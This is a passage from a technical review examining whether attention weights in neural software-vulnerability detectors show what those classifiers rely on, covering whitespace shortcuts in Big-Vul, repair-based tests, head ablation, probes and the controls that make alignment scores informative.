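Cheng and colleagues tested whether detectors recognise a repair they have not seen. They selected 100 correctly flagged functions from each part of their SARD data and repaired them in new ways, using only tokens that already occurred in SARD. One function copies up to 99 bytes from a 50-byte buffer. The dataset's own repair enlarges that buffer to 100 bytes. Cheng and colleagues instead shrank the destination, whose size determines how much the function copies, or limited the copy to 50 bytes.

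The seven detectors, all graph or recurrent networks, still flagged 68 to 90% of the functions repaired by hand. Their accuracy was 55 to 87 points higher on the repairs included in the SARD dataset. The detectors had evidently learned what those repairs look like, which helped little with other repairs of the same bug.

Some of these warnings may have been right, however. As Cheng and colleagues print it, the version that shrinks the destination to 50 bytes still writes to position 99 in a later line, so that repair would remove one memory error and create another. The version that limits the copy does not have this problem, and faulty repairs are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

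Results from masking lines support the same explanation. For TokenLSTM, the recurrent network that reads plain tokens, the class score fell by 0.53 when the lines changed by the dataset's repair were masked, but by only 0.14 when the lines that trigger the bug were masked.

Cheng and colleagues also made 100 random edits to each correctly flagged function, each affecting one to three tokens or statements. Depending on the detector, 43 to 90% of the edits that changed the prediction from "vulnerable" to "safe" touched neither the lines that trigger the bug nor the lines that the repair changes. They conclude that irrelevant changes easily mislead the detectors. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because most random edits land on irrelevant code. If a tenth of the code is relevant, and editing it is five times as likely to change the prediction as editing the rest, 64% of the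 edits that change the prediction will still be to irrelevant code.

The vulnerability detector DeepWukong replaces variable names with symbols such as `VAR1` and `VAR2`, but a fault in its data preparation gave the same variable different symbols in the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function. DeepWukong classified both versions correctly. When Cheng and colleagues changed the order of the symbols, it got both wrong. The change did not affect the program's behaviour, so the detector relied on the numbering for these functions.

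### The whitespace in Big-Vul

LineVul's F1 score on Big-Vul was 0.91 as published but 0.39 when Steenhoek and colleagues joined all tokens with single spaces. Other differences between the two experiments could have caused the drop. *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) got a score of only 0.27 with its own LineVul on cleaned data, then tested the cause directly by retraining LineVul and UniXcoder on the original data after each cleaning step.

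| Cleaning step | LineVul F1 | UniXcoder F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Remove blank lines | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Remove comments | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Trim spaces at the start and end of lines | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Trimming the spaces accounts for nearly the whole drop. The paper attributes this to transformers processing every token, including those without meaning in C. This explains how a model can detect indentation, but not why indentation helps it so much. Both models could learn from the trimmed code and still did badly, so the spaces must have contained information about the label. Indentation shows which statements belong together, but braces show this too, so losing that information is very unlikely to explain a 50-point drop. More likely, the vulnerable and safe functions in Big-Vul are formatted differently, perhaps because of how the dataset's creators extracted them.

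Most of LineVul's published score therefore probably comes from a shortcut, but its reliance on whitespace depends on the dataset it was trained on. When Das and colleagues automatically re-indented the SARD functions, its precision and recall changed by less than half a point.

*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) varied the whitespace without retraining. Removing line breaks from the test functions lowered the performance of PDBERT, a detector that had seen line breaks in training, by about 6.9%. This test measures how one trained classifier reacts to the change, but it can't distinguish reliance on a shortcut from confusion over an unfamiliar format, an ambiguity that retraining avoids.

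A second reason to distrust the 0.91 comes from *VulValidate* (2026), which corrected Big-Vul's labels and rescored LineVul without retraining it. Precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47, so many of the predictions originally counted as correct had matched wrong labels. Knowledge of vulnerabilities can't explain those matches, because the functions are not vulnerable, but features left over from how the dataset was made, such as formatting, could.

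### Did attention reveal the shortcuts?

Neither Das and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues recorded attention weights while they edited the code, so their experiments can't show whether the weights reveal what a classifier relies on. The whitespace case offers indirect evidence, because the CodeBERT and LineVul classifiers that Pintore and colleagues trained on Big-Vul have very different F1 scores despite sharing an architecture. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* reports that the usual data preparation for CodeBERT removes line breaks, tabs and repeated spaces. If Pintore and colleagues prepared their CodeBERT data this way, their two classifiers differ mainly in whether they could use the whitespace.

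Yet the two classifiers had almost the same Detection Alignment in both the first and last layers. These scores gave no reason to suspect that one classifier relied heavily on formatting.

How researchers process attention can also hide a classifier's reliance on indentation. Syntax trees omit spaces, so scores based on those trees do too. If a line ranking like LineVul's counts the spaces at the start of each line, a deeply indented `strcpy` can rank high because of its indentation, and an analyst may wrongly attribute the rank to the dangerous call.

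Weights for single tokens might have been more revealing. To test this, researchers could train a classifier on the original Big-Vul, re-indent each test function, and record how much the class score changes. They could then check whether the score changes most for the functions whose indentation received the most attention.

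## Tests that change the attention or switch off heads

Editing a program can show that a classifier relies on some property of the code, but not that it does so through attention. To test that, researchers have to change the attention. If a classifier finds bugs by attending to potentially vulnerable statements (PVS), its accuracy should rise when it attends to them more and fall when it attends to them less. Changing its attention to unrelated code should affect accuracy less. Researchers need this comparison because almost any change to a trained network affects its output. Most experiments also change more than the attention weights, since researchers add text to the input, add a term to the training objective, or remove a head and all the information it passes on.

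### Copying vulnerable statements to the front of the input

Steenhoek and colleagues tried two ways to improve their 16 classifiers by pointing out the PVS in the input. Mark inserts a special token before and after every token of a PVS. Prepend copies up to 100 tokens of these statements to the front of the function, followed by a separator. For `greet`, Prepend would put copies of lines 3 and 4 before the whole function.

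Mark improved the F1 score in only 7 of the 16 settings, and CodeT5's score on Devign fell from 58.79 to 4.67. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest that the markers pushed code out of the input. This is plausible, because adding two markers per token triples the length of a marked statement. Marking 100 tokens in a 400-token function lengthens it to 600 tokens, but the models accept only 512.

Prepend did better. The table shows how much it changed each F1 score.

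| Model | D2A | Devign | Big-Vul | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | +0.28 | −3.44 | −2.51 | +0.97 |
| UniXcoder | +9.57 | +5.23 | −0.43 | +2.14 |
| CodeT5 | +8.35 | +1.74 | +0.76 | +3.32 |
| LineVul | −0.53 | +4.51 | −3.02 | +2.53 |

F1 rose in 11 of 16 settings. If Prepend had no effect and each change were a coin flip, 11 or more rises would occur about 10% of the time. The two largest gains are on D2A, where even the improved classifiers score below the 69.6 achieved by labeling every function vulnerable. None of them beats that rule on Devign either, so F1 may have risen on these two datasets because the classifiers flagged more functions. The results on ReVeal are more convincing, because all four models improved and the same rule scores only about 18.

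Attention alignment with PVS rose in every setting, by 51 to 232% on average. Steenhoek and colleagues call the overall rise strong evidence that the models learned to use the marked statements. But they counted the copied tokens as marked code, which raises the score by itself. If a share *p* of the original tokens is marked, random tokens have an IoU of about *p*/(2 − *p*). Copying all the marked tokens to the front raises this chance level to *p*. With a quarter of the code marked, it goes from 0.14 to 0.25, a 75% rise with no change in how the model distributes attention.

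This effect can't quite double the score, so it doesn't explain the largest increases. Other attention patterns might explain them. A head that links identical tokens would now attend more to the PVS, since every copied token appears twice. A head that favours the start of the input would do the same. To rule these out, researchers could count only the tokens in their original positions, or copy an equal number of harmless statements to the front and compare the results.

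Alignment rose while F1 fell in five settings, and Steenhoek and colleagues accept that alignment with PVS is not enough to detect bugs. Prepend also reduced alignment with the buggy paths in D2A, and they could not determine why. If they did not count the copies as part of a path, any attention to the copies would automatically lower that score.

They also tried a more direct method, Highlight-Transformer, which was designed for summarising documents and gives chosen tokens larger attention weights. It did not improve performance. This experiment comes closest of theirs to testing attention itself, but it is only weak evidence against the idea that the classifiers just needed to attend more to PVS, because they call their attempt naive and give no scores.

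### Telling a language model which line to check

Researchers can shift the attention of an instruction-following model by changing the prompt. In *If LLMs Would Just Look*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) inserted a vulnerability at line 70 of a program and asked a language model to find it. The model wrongly named lines 18, 82 and 92, which also had the most attention. When they added an instruction to pay attention to line 70, attention to that line rose sharply and the model found the vulnerability. In the original program, where line 70 was harmless, the same instruction raised attention much less and did not cause a false alarm.

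The harmless version is a useful control, but this was an exploratory test on one program. The instruction also told the model which line to examine. The extra attention may have helped the model find the bug, or the wording may have caused both the extra attention and the detection. Li and colleagues then trained a separate classifier to recognise vulnerable lines from such changes in attention. That classifier can work well in either case, because it only needs the changes to correlate with vulnerable lines.

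### Training heads to attend to syntax

Gesi and Ahmed changed attention through fine-tuning. They first compared CodeBERT's attention in correct and incorrect predictions on a cloze test, in which the model fills in a missing word in a Java function. In correct predictions, the heads gave significantly more attention to identifiers, operators and modifiers such as `public`, and to method signatures, `if`-`else` statements and `return` statements. Attention to Boolean values and `while` statements did not differ significantly. The model was right in 84.62% of cases with high attention to the method signature and 74.83% of cases with low attention.

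These differences do not show that attention to syntax made the predictions correct. Seven of the eight kinds of token that Gesi and Ahmed examined received more attention in correct predictions. Since each row of weights sums to one, other tokens must have received less, perhaps the summary token and the end marker. Alternatively, the correct cases may have been shorter functions, which have fewer tokens to share the attention and may be easier to complete. The two accuracies are far above the 64.57% that CodeBERT scored on the cloze test in a later experiment, so the comparison must have used different data or left out many hard cases.

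Their method, SyntaGuid, adds a second term to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + α Σ ‖H − P‖

H is the attention table of a guided head, and P is a table with 1s in the columns for the chosen kind of token and 0s everywhere else. The sum covers all guided heads, which are between a quarter and all of the heads in each layer. The factor α falls steadily to zero during fine-tuning, so by the end only the task loss remains.

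A head can't match P exactly if the code has more than one token of the chosen kind, because its weights must sum to one. The closest match divides its attention equally among those tokens. For `strcpy(buf, name)`, a head guided towards identifiers would put a third of its attention on each of the three names, whatever token it was updating. In the earlier example, the head's weights from `strcpy` were 0.67 on `buf` and 0.24 on `name`. SyntaGuid would push that head towards identifiers in general and away from a specific link between the call and its destination.

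Gesi and Ahmed tested SyntaGuid on three tasks. For comparison, they also guided heads towards special tokens and the next or previous token, which are patterns that ignore syntax.

| Heads guided towards | Cloze test, accuracy | Clone detection, F1 | Java to C# translation, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.57% | 0.941 | 59.00% |
| Special tokens and neighbours | 64.95% | 0.948 | 60.21% |
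| Syntax | 67.82% | 0.950 | 61.93% |

The largest gain, 3.25 percentage points, is on the cloze test. F1 rose by just 0.009 on clone detection, the only code classification task in the usual sense. Guidance that ignored syntax raised it by 0.007, so most of the gain may come from adding any extra training objective. Training on that objective also changes all of the model's parameters, not just those that set the attention weights.

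Gesi and Ahmed also report that SyntaGuid fixed 28.3% of the wrong predictions in clone detection. Their counts of correct predictions for the unguided and fully guided models equal precision multiplied by the number of test pairs, so the 28.3% covers only false alarms. The share of reported clones that were wrong fell from 5.3% to 3.8%, while recall rose only from 0.935 to 0.938.

### Switching off attention heads

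In head ablation, researchers switch off a head in a trained model and check whether the output changes, without retraining the model or changing the input. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. Kadem and Zheng explain that zeros can produce internal vectors unlike any that the later layers received in training, so a drop in accuracy may reflect these unusual vectors rather than the loss of what the head normally does. Mean ablation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

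A small drop is no easier to interpret, because other heads may serve the same function. Sharma, Fard and colleagues compared the attention distributions of the 144 heads in their BERT model and found that many were similar, slightly more so for code than for English. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that removing up to 40% of BERT's heads (about 58), starting with the least important, caused no noticeable loss, but removing more caused a sharp drop. Kadem and Zheng add that some backup heads become active only after others are removed, and that one head can serve several purposes. Ablation might therefore show that a head is necessary without showing for which purpose.

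A good experiment therefore compares the chosen heads with random ones. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), researchers selected the five heads in each of several language models that most strongly showed induction, in which a token attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of itself. They ablated these heads, the larger group they belonged to, and matched sets of random heads. In GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, removing only the five heads had little effect because other heads compensated, so even a very clear attention pattern did not mean that the model needed those particular heads.

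### Ablation in a model that detects vulnerabilities

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, applied ablation to vulnerability detection. They studied Gemma-2-2b, a general language model with 2 billion parameters and 208 attention heads, without fine-tuning it. It classified 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable. They scored each head by comparing its attention on the vulnerable and safe functions that the model had classified correctly:

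importance = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 × (H_safe − H_vulnerable)

Here m is the head's average largest attention weight, and H is its average entropy, which is higher when the attention is more evenly spread. A head with m = 0.6 and H = 1.0 on safe code, but m = 0.4 and H = 1.5 on vulnerable code, has a score of (0.4 − 0.6) + 0.5 × (1.0 − 1.5) = −0.45. A negative score means the head's attention is more concentrated when the input is safe code.

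The five highest-ranked heads scored between −0.41 and −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that the model mainly relies on "safety detectors", heads that recognise safe patterns such as bounds checks, and that it labels code vulnerable when these heads detect none.

Differences in function length could produce similar scores. The entropy of attention spread evenly over *n* tokens is the natural logarithm of *n*, so it rises by 0.69 when the length doubles. If the vulnerable functions were twice as long as the safe ones, a head that always spread its attention evenly would score about −0.35. Al Atiiq and colleagues also report that vulnerable functions activate about 25,000 to 220,000 internal features per layer, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for safe functions. A single token's hidden vector has only 2,304 entries, so these counts presumably cover all tokens, and the difference suggests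 that the vulnerable functions were much longer.

For the ablation experiments, they used only functions that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall.

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
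| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These results cover only one head, which ranks fifth by importance. They don't include the top-ranked head, which is in layer 5, or a random head. The experiment therefore can't show whether the highest-ranked heads are the necessary ones.

The result for this one head also fits poorly with the idea of safety detectors. If the head recognised safe code, removing it should have made safe functions look vulnerable. Instead, 95.1% of the safe functions kept their label, while more than a third of the vulnerable ones changed to "safe". The same imbalance appears in every row, so any damage to this model may produce it.

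One possible reason is that the model answers "safe" by default and needs positive evidence to answer "vulnerable", which is the opposite of detecting vulnerabilities by the absence of safe patterns. The percentages match a sample of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If these are all the functions that the model classified correctly, it recognised only 83 of 236 vulnerable functions but 222 of 236 safe ones.

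Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that attackers could fool the model by adding irrelevant bounds checks to vulnerable code. Adding such checks would also be a good test of their explanation. The explanation would have much better support if an added check made the supposed safety heads concentrate and changed the label to "safe", and if the label stayed "vulnerable" with those heads switched off.

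A similar test would suit fine-tuned classifiers. Steenhoek and colleagues found individual heads whose attention overlapped with PVS at an average IoU of up to 50%, but they did not switch those heads off. Researchers could remove them from a CodeBERT classifier, remove random heads from the same layers for comparison, and measure the class score each time.

### Attention trained to locate bugs

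A model's own attention may be a poor guide to the information in its vectors. In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) trained a new attention layer to find bugs using those vectors. Their Bug Attention Probe takes the token vectors from one layer of a frozen Llama model and learns to predict whether the code is buggy, with no bug locations given during training. To locate a bug, they average the probe's attention weights for the last token over its heads and add them up for each line.

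They compared the probe with WELL, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model to detect bugs and then ranks lines by the model's last-layer attention. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked line contained a bug, on average across eight datasets and on two of them, which consist of artificial programs with security weaknesses.

| Method | All eight datasets | Juliet, C | Juliet, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
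| Random line | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked for the buggy line | 18.1% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Attention of fine-tuned CodeBERT | 22.6% | 5.9% | 21.6% |
| Attention of fine-tuned Llama (11 billion parameters) | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug Attention Probe on the same Llama | 35.0% | 21.7% | 9.6% |

The Llama model's own attention was worse than random choice at finding the buggy line, because it was almost always highest on the first line. This resembles the attention sink at the first position in GPT-2. Yet the probe, using vectors from the same kind of model, found the buggy line about a third of the time. The vectors therefore contain information about the location of bugs that doesn't show up in the last layer's attention.

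The comparison with CodeBERT is less clear. The probe draws on a much larger model, and CodeBERT's attention was more than twice as accurate on the Java security programs. On the C programs, which are closer to the usual vulnerability datasets, CodeBERT's attention was no better than chance.

The probe is a separate classifier, so its success does not show that Llama uses this information when asked to find a bug. The probe's weights describe only what the probe takes from the vectors. They are closer to its prediction than most of a transformer's weights, since only one small network follows them, but the vectors they multiply already mix information from many tokens.

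Lbath and Amini found a similar gap in vulnerability detection. Their detector also uses a trained attention layer to combine a language model's token vectors into a risk score. When they gave the same models the same prompts and asked for a direct answer, accuracy on PrimeVul was 7.4 to 8.7 points lower. In a separate test with one model, replacing the trained attention with a plain average lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, which suggests that some tokens carry more useful information than others.

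### Ranking two versions of a function

Some information about vulnerabilities may be hard to assign to any token or line. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied eight code models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using pairs of C functions before and after a security fix. For each layer, they subtracted the average vector of the repaired functions from that of the vulnerable ones. The dot product of this difference and a function's vector gives the function's risk score.

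In new pairs, the vulnerable version had the higher score 87 to 88% of the time across most layers, compared with 50% for guessing. Averages for groups of the eight models were 83 to 86%. But when Melo and colleagues trained a linear classifier to label functions one at a time, its AUROC peaked at 0.648. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

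Three invented pairs show how both results can be true.

| Pair | Score of vulnerable version | Score of repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| C | 9.1 | 9.0 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in every pair, but no threshold separates the vulnerable functions from the repaired ones. The vulnerable function scores higher in six of the nine possible comparisons between a vulnerable function and a repaired one, so the AUROC is 0.67. The scores vary mostly with what the functions do, and the fix changes them only slightly.

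Melo and colleagues checked two simpler explanations for the weak classification. The vulnerable versions were 20% longer on average, but removing the effect of length left the peak AUROC at 0.64 to 0.66. A small nonlinear classifier did no better than the linear one. Larger classifiers, or ones that select particular tokens, might still do better.

Every pair in the ranking result consists of code before and after an edit, so the direction may partly reflect how programmers' edits change code in general, and these checks do not address that possibility. Melo and colleagues suggest testing the direction on edits that fix no vulnerability, such as refactoring, but they found too few suitable examples in C. They also did not change the vectors along this direction to see whether the models' answers changed, so the models may encode the difference between the two versions without relying on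 it.

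## What a mismatch or a match shows

Attention weights alone are rarely enough to explain a low or high alignment score. Researchers often take a low score as evidence that a classifier relies on a shortcut, and a high score as evidence that it has learned what makes code vulnerable, but either score can have other explanations.

### Explanations for a low score

Suppose a classifier correctly labels `greet` vulnerable but gives little attention to line 4, where the overflow happens. There are at least five possible explanations.

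| Explanation | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| The classifier relies on a shortcut | Editing the suspected feature, such as the indentation, changes the class score, but repairing the overflow does not |
| The marked lines are wrong | Repairing the bug lowers the score, and the most-attended lines turn out to be part of the bug |
| The researcher read the wrong head or layer | Another head attends to line 4, and switching it off changes the score more than switching off random heads |
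| The information had already moved to another token | Blocking attention to line 4 in the early layers changes the score, although the later layers attend to other tokens |
| The work happened outside attention | Repairing the bug lowers the score just as much when the researcher keeps the attention weights at their old values |

The last explanation involves the small network that follows attention in every layer. It processes each token's vector separately, so it could respond to the name `strcpy` without information from any other token. To test this, a researcher could correct a faulty length check by changing `<=` to `<`, which keeps the number of tokens the same, and run the classifier on the corrected code with the attention weights from the faulty version. If the score falls as far as it does with the corrected code's own weights, the classifier can distinguish the two versions without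 changing where it attends.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, but there is independent evidence that shortcuts are available. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* describes a simple classifier trained on word counts alone, ignoring word order. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on Big-Vul, where the best published detector reached 0.96. On Devign, its F1 of 0.62 was no better than the score from calling every function vulnerable, though its accuracy of 63% was about ten points higher than always guessing the more common label would give. On DiverseVul, a newer dataset, its F1 was only 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best detector.

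The Big-Vul result is hard to reconcile with CodeBERT's F1 of about 0.40 after Steenhoek and colleagues normalised the whitespace, since CodeBERT received the same words. The word counts may have preserved some trace of the formatting, or the two experiments may have split the data differently. Either way, a model can score well on Big-Vul without comparing a buffer's size with a string's length. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* acknowledges that this doesn't prove any particular transformer uses the same shortcut.

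The marks may well be wrong, too, because careful reviewers disagree even about which functions are vulnerable. *VulValidate*, which bases its verdicts on running the code, disagreed with the reviewers in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* on 20 of the 63 Big-Vul functions both had judged. It rejected 11 functions that the reviewers had accepted, and for ten of these it recorded a specific reason, such as a fix that changed only whitespace in that function.

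### Vulnerabilities that consist of missing code

The fault in `greet` is a missing length check, which no head can attend to because it isn't in the code. A good detector would have to detect that the copy is unprotected. Suppose one head links each copy to the condition that protects it. In the repaired function, `strcpy` gives most of its attention to that condition. In the original, the weights still have to sum to one, so the attention goes elsewhere, perhaps to a bracket or the summary token. The classifier could use this shift to detect the overflow, but the alignment score would count the redirected attention as attention to irrelevant code.

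Many vulnerabilities are fixed by only adding code. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) presents VulSpot, a dataset with 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions, 32.6% of which have such a fix. Most of these functions, about 27% of the total, have no changed line to mark. In the other 6% or so, comparing the old and new code does mark a line, but for a bad reason, such as a change in its indentation. Three quarters of the functions come from the Linux kernel, but fixes that only add code are about as common (32.4%) in a version of the dataset where the kernel supplies only 30% of the vulnerable functions.

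The share varies by type of bug. It is 42% for memory leaks, where the fix often inserts a missing `free`, and 40% for null pointer dereferences, where the fix often inserts a check. It is 29 to 30% for out-of-bounds reads and writes, and 19% for integer overflows.

Even a fix that changes existing lines can leave the exploitable statement unchanged. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) identified the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul. In 113 of the functions, the fix changed none of these statements, and in 58 it only inserted code. A classifier that attended only to the exploitable statements would therefore attend to none of the changed lines in more than half of the functions. A language model proposed the statements and two researchers checked them. They revised the list for only six functions, so it may still contain some of the model's mistakes.

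Missing marks also lower published scores. If a function has no marked line, its Detection Alignment (DA) is zero no matter where the classifier attends. Pintore and colleagues appear to include all 1,055 vulnerable test functions in their averages. If 27% of those had no marked line, the same share as in VulSpot, a perfect classifier would average only 0.73. A measured average of 0.12 would then correspond to 0.16 on the functions with marks.

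One solution is to mark the existing statement that the new code protects. Ouchebara and Dupont look for a statement that shares a variable with the inserted code. In one example, a fix adds a null pointer check, and they mark the `memcpy` that uses the pointer. For `greet`, this method should mark line 4, because the copy uses the same variables as the missing length check. The method finds a location for 99.3% of the functions that previously had no marks. In 54.5% of these functions, the match follows a specific pattern, such as a check and the use it protects, but in 27.7% the only link is a shared name. The researchers have not yet checked the matches by hand.

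Memory leaks are harder to label because no single statement triggers them. In *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) mark the last statement that runs in the function, since the program should have released the memory by then. The convention is reasonable, but an attention head that always attended to the end of a function would align well with it.

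Marks for potentially vulnerable statements (PVS) avoid the problem of empty labels, because `strcpy` is marked whether or not a check is missing. For the same reason, many repairs leave the marks unchanged. To test whether a classifier responds to the missing check, a researcher could insert `if (strlen(name) < sizeof buf)` before the copy in one version of `greet` and before the `printf` in another. Both versions contain the same added code, but only the first is safe.

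### Vulnerabilities that depend on other code

Whether `greet` is safe depends on its callers. One program might call it only with five-letter names, while another passes it text from the internet. A classifier that receives only the function computes the same attention weights and class score in both cases.

Estimates of how common such vulnerabilities are differ widely, mainly because they measure different things.

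| Source | Sample | What counts as dependence on other code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* | 151 vulnerable functions | The function alone does not establish that it is vulnerable | 100% |
| *Graph Is the Verifier* | 138 vulnerable functions | A language model judges that the label requires evidence from outside the function | 71.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 769 vulnerabilities | The fix and the statement that triggers the bug are in different functions | 24.3% |

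The first definition is the strictest about what can be established from a function alone. Under the third, `greet` would not count because the overflow and its fix are in the same function, even though the danger depends on the callers. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), the language model also received a summary of the confirmed defect, which may have made some functions look easier to judge than they are. This could explain part of the gap between 71.7% and 100%. When the model classified outside evidence as necessary, that evidence was most often in a function that the code calls (60%), followed by checks in the callers (19%).

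Functions labelled safe have the same problem. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* examines 90 such functions and, for 82 of them, invents a plausible surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable. It concludes that shortcuts are the only plausible explanation for good scores on these datasets. That is too strong as a general claim, because code can make a vulnerability likely without proving it. An unchecked `strcpy` from a parameter is risky even if nobody knows the callers. A classifier that raised its vulnerability score because of such a call would be using relevant evidence, although it couldn't be certain of the label.

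Familiarity with other functions can also fill some of the gap. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux kernel bug that combines both difficulties. A function calls `devm_kasprintf` and uses the result without checking whether it is null. The missing check matters only because the call can fail when memory runs out, and the calling function does not show this. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, consistently labeled such code safe until it also received the code of the called functions. A kernel developer might already know that the call can fail, and a classifier could learn this from other examples. Attention to the call would then be appropriate, but the knowledge that makes it useful would be in the classifier's parameters, not in the input.

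Cleaner datasets still have this problem. PrimeVul's creators tried to exclude fixes that change several functions, but *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* gives examples of single-function fixes that still depend on other code. Pinzger and colleagues dropped four PrimeVul pairs because the vulnerability was a missing statement whose effect appeared only in other functions, so the paired functions contained nothing for them to mark.

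Supplying the missing code is difficult for the older classifiers. *CTX-Coder* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the functions within three calls of a vulnerable one can total 600 to 900 lines, far more than fits into 512 tokens. Access to the whole project is also not enough by itself. Pinzger and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, tools to search each project, and it labelled both versions correctly in 42% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from independent coin flips.

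### Explanations for a high score

An alignment score can be high by chance if program analysis marks much of the code. Comparing it with the score for randomly chosen tokens would reveal this. If the marked tokens are of a kind that the model attends to everywhere, such as identifiers or operators, the random tokens should be of the same kinds. For `strcpy(buf, name)`, a researcher would draw three names, two brackets and a comma at random. An attention head that attends to names everywhere would then score no better on the marked statement than on the random tokens.

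A head's attention can also align well with vulnerable code without affecting the output. If switching the head off leaves the class score unchanged, its alignment is not evidence of reliance, though other heads may serve the same function.

The hardest case to detect is a classifier that attends to the right statements without using their meaning. In the Big-Vul data of Steenhoek and colleagues, vulnerable functions have on average 2.9 times as many PVS as non-vulnerable ones. A classifier could attend to these statements and use only their number, without distinguishing safe ones from unsafe ones. Its alignment would be high, and its class score would even depend on the marked code. In D2A the two averages are almost equal, so counting PVS would help little there. To detect counting, a researcher could add several harmless array accesses to a safe function and check whether the score rises.

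### Controls that make a score informative

The simplest control is to score random sets of tokens, each as large as the marked set, in the same functions. Cheng and colleagues did this for their explanation methods, with five random selections per function. They also calculated the highest score a method could reach with the number of tokens it was allowed to select. Stein and colleagues compared their probe with randomly chosen lines. Neither Steenhoek and colleagues nor Pintore and colleagues report a random baseline, although their alignment scores are among the most direct evidence about attention in vulnerability classifiers.

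A second control is to measure the same model before fine-tuning, to find out how much of the score comes from pre-training. Anand and colleagues made this comparison for syntax and data flow, but neither of the two vulnerability studies reports it.

CodeBERT's pre-training did not include C, so its attention might change during fine-tuning simply because it adapts to the new language. A third control is to train another copy of the model on the same functions with randomly shuffled labels. That copy also adapts to C, but cannot learn anything general about vulnerabilities. If its alignment rises just as much, the rise is not due to the correct labels. Neither Steenhoek and colleagues nor Pintore and colleagues report this control. The closest comparison is with the classifiers that Pintore and colleagues trained on Devign, which had almost the same first-layer DA as those trained on Big-Vul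 but could barely do the task.

The fourth control uses pairs of functions from before and after a fix. The two versions usually have the same author, style and purpose, which rules out many shortcuts. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether detectors respond consistently to changes related to a vulnerability, because accuracy on separate functions can't show why a detector assigned a label. Applying this test to attention requires measuring the weights and the class score on both versions. If neither changes, the classifier has not detected the repair, even if its attention closely matches the marked code.

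When VulSpot is split randomly, half of the vulnerable test functions have their repaired version in the training data, so researchers should keep both versions of a function in the same part of the split. Cheng and colleagues also kept only pairs whose two versions had the same number of lines, so that length could not reveal the label, and retrained four detectors on them, none of which was a transformer. For TokenLSTM, a recurrent network that reads plain tokens, masking the lines changed by the fix lowered the class score by 0.53 before retraining and 0.59 after. Masking the lines that trigger the bug lowered it by 0.14 before and 0.11 after. Training on pairs made this detector rely slightly more on the lines that differ between the versions and less on the dangerous operation itself. For ReVeal, a graph network, the effect of masking the changed lines fell slightly, from 0.18 to 0.15.

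### Conclusions that the evidence permits

These controls can show that a classifier's attention favours the marked code and that this preference comes from the vulnerability labels, but showing that the classifier relies on that code requires editing it and checking whether the score changes. In the table below, "high" alignment means higher than for random tokens and higher than in the model before fine-tuning, and the edits are assumed to cover many functions. If edits to the bug and edits to a shortcut both change the score, the classifier relies on both, and the sizes of the two effects show which matters more.

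Das and colleagues tested LineVul on artificial programs. Its predictions never changed when they removed a bug, but its precision fell sharply when they replaced the programmers' names for variables and functions. In these tests, LineVul therefore belongs in one of the two rows for shortcuts, whatever its alignment. When a vulnerability depends on code outside the function, the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the label, so even the most favourable row supports only a warning that the function is risky.

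| Alignment | Repairing the bug | Irrelevant edits | Conclusion about learned reasoning | Conclusion about trusting the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Lowers the score | No effect | It relies on the bug or on something close to it; near-miss repairs, such as `<=` for `<`, can test whether it reasons about the bug | Reasonable for the kinds of bug and code tested |
| High | No effect | Change the score | It attends to the bug but relies on a shortcut | Unsafe on code without the shortcut, even if the highlighted lines look right |
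| High | No effect | No effect | There is no evidence that it uses what it attends to | No basis for trust; it may give almost every function the same label |
| Low | Lowers the score | No effect | It relies on the bug or on something close to it, by a route that the alignment score missed | As reasonable as with high alignment, but the attention weights are a poor guide to the faulty lines |
| Low | No effect | Change the score | It relies on a shortcut | Unsafe on code without the shortcut |
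| Low | No effect | No effect | Unknown; the edits have not found what it relies on | No basis for trust until further tests |
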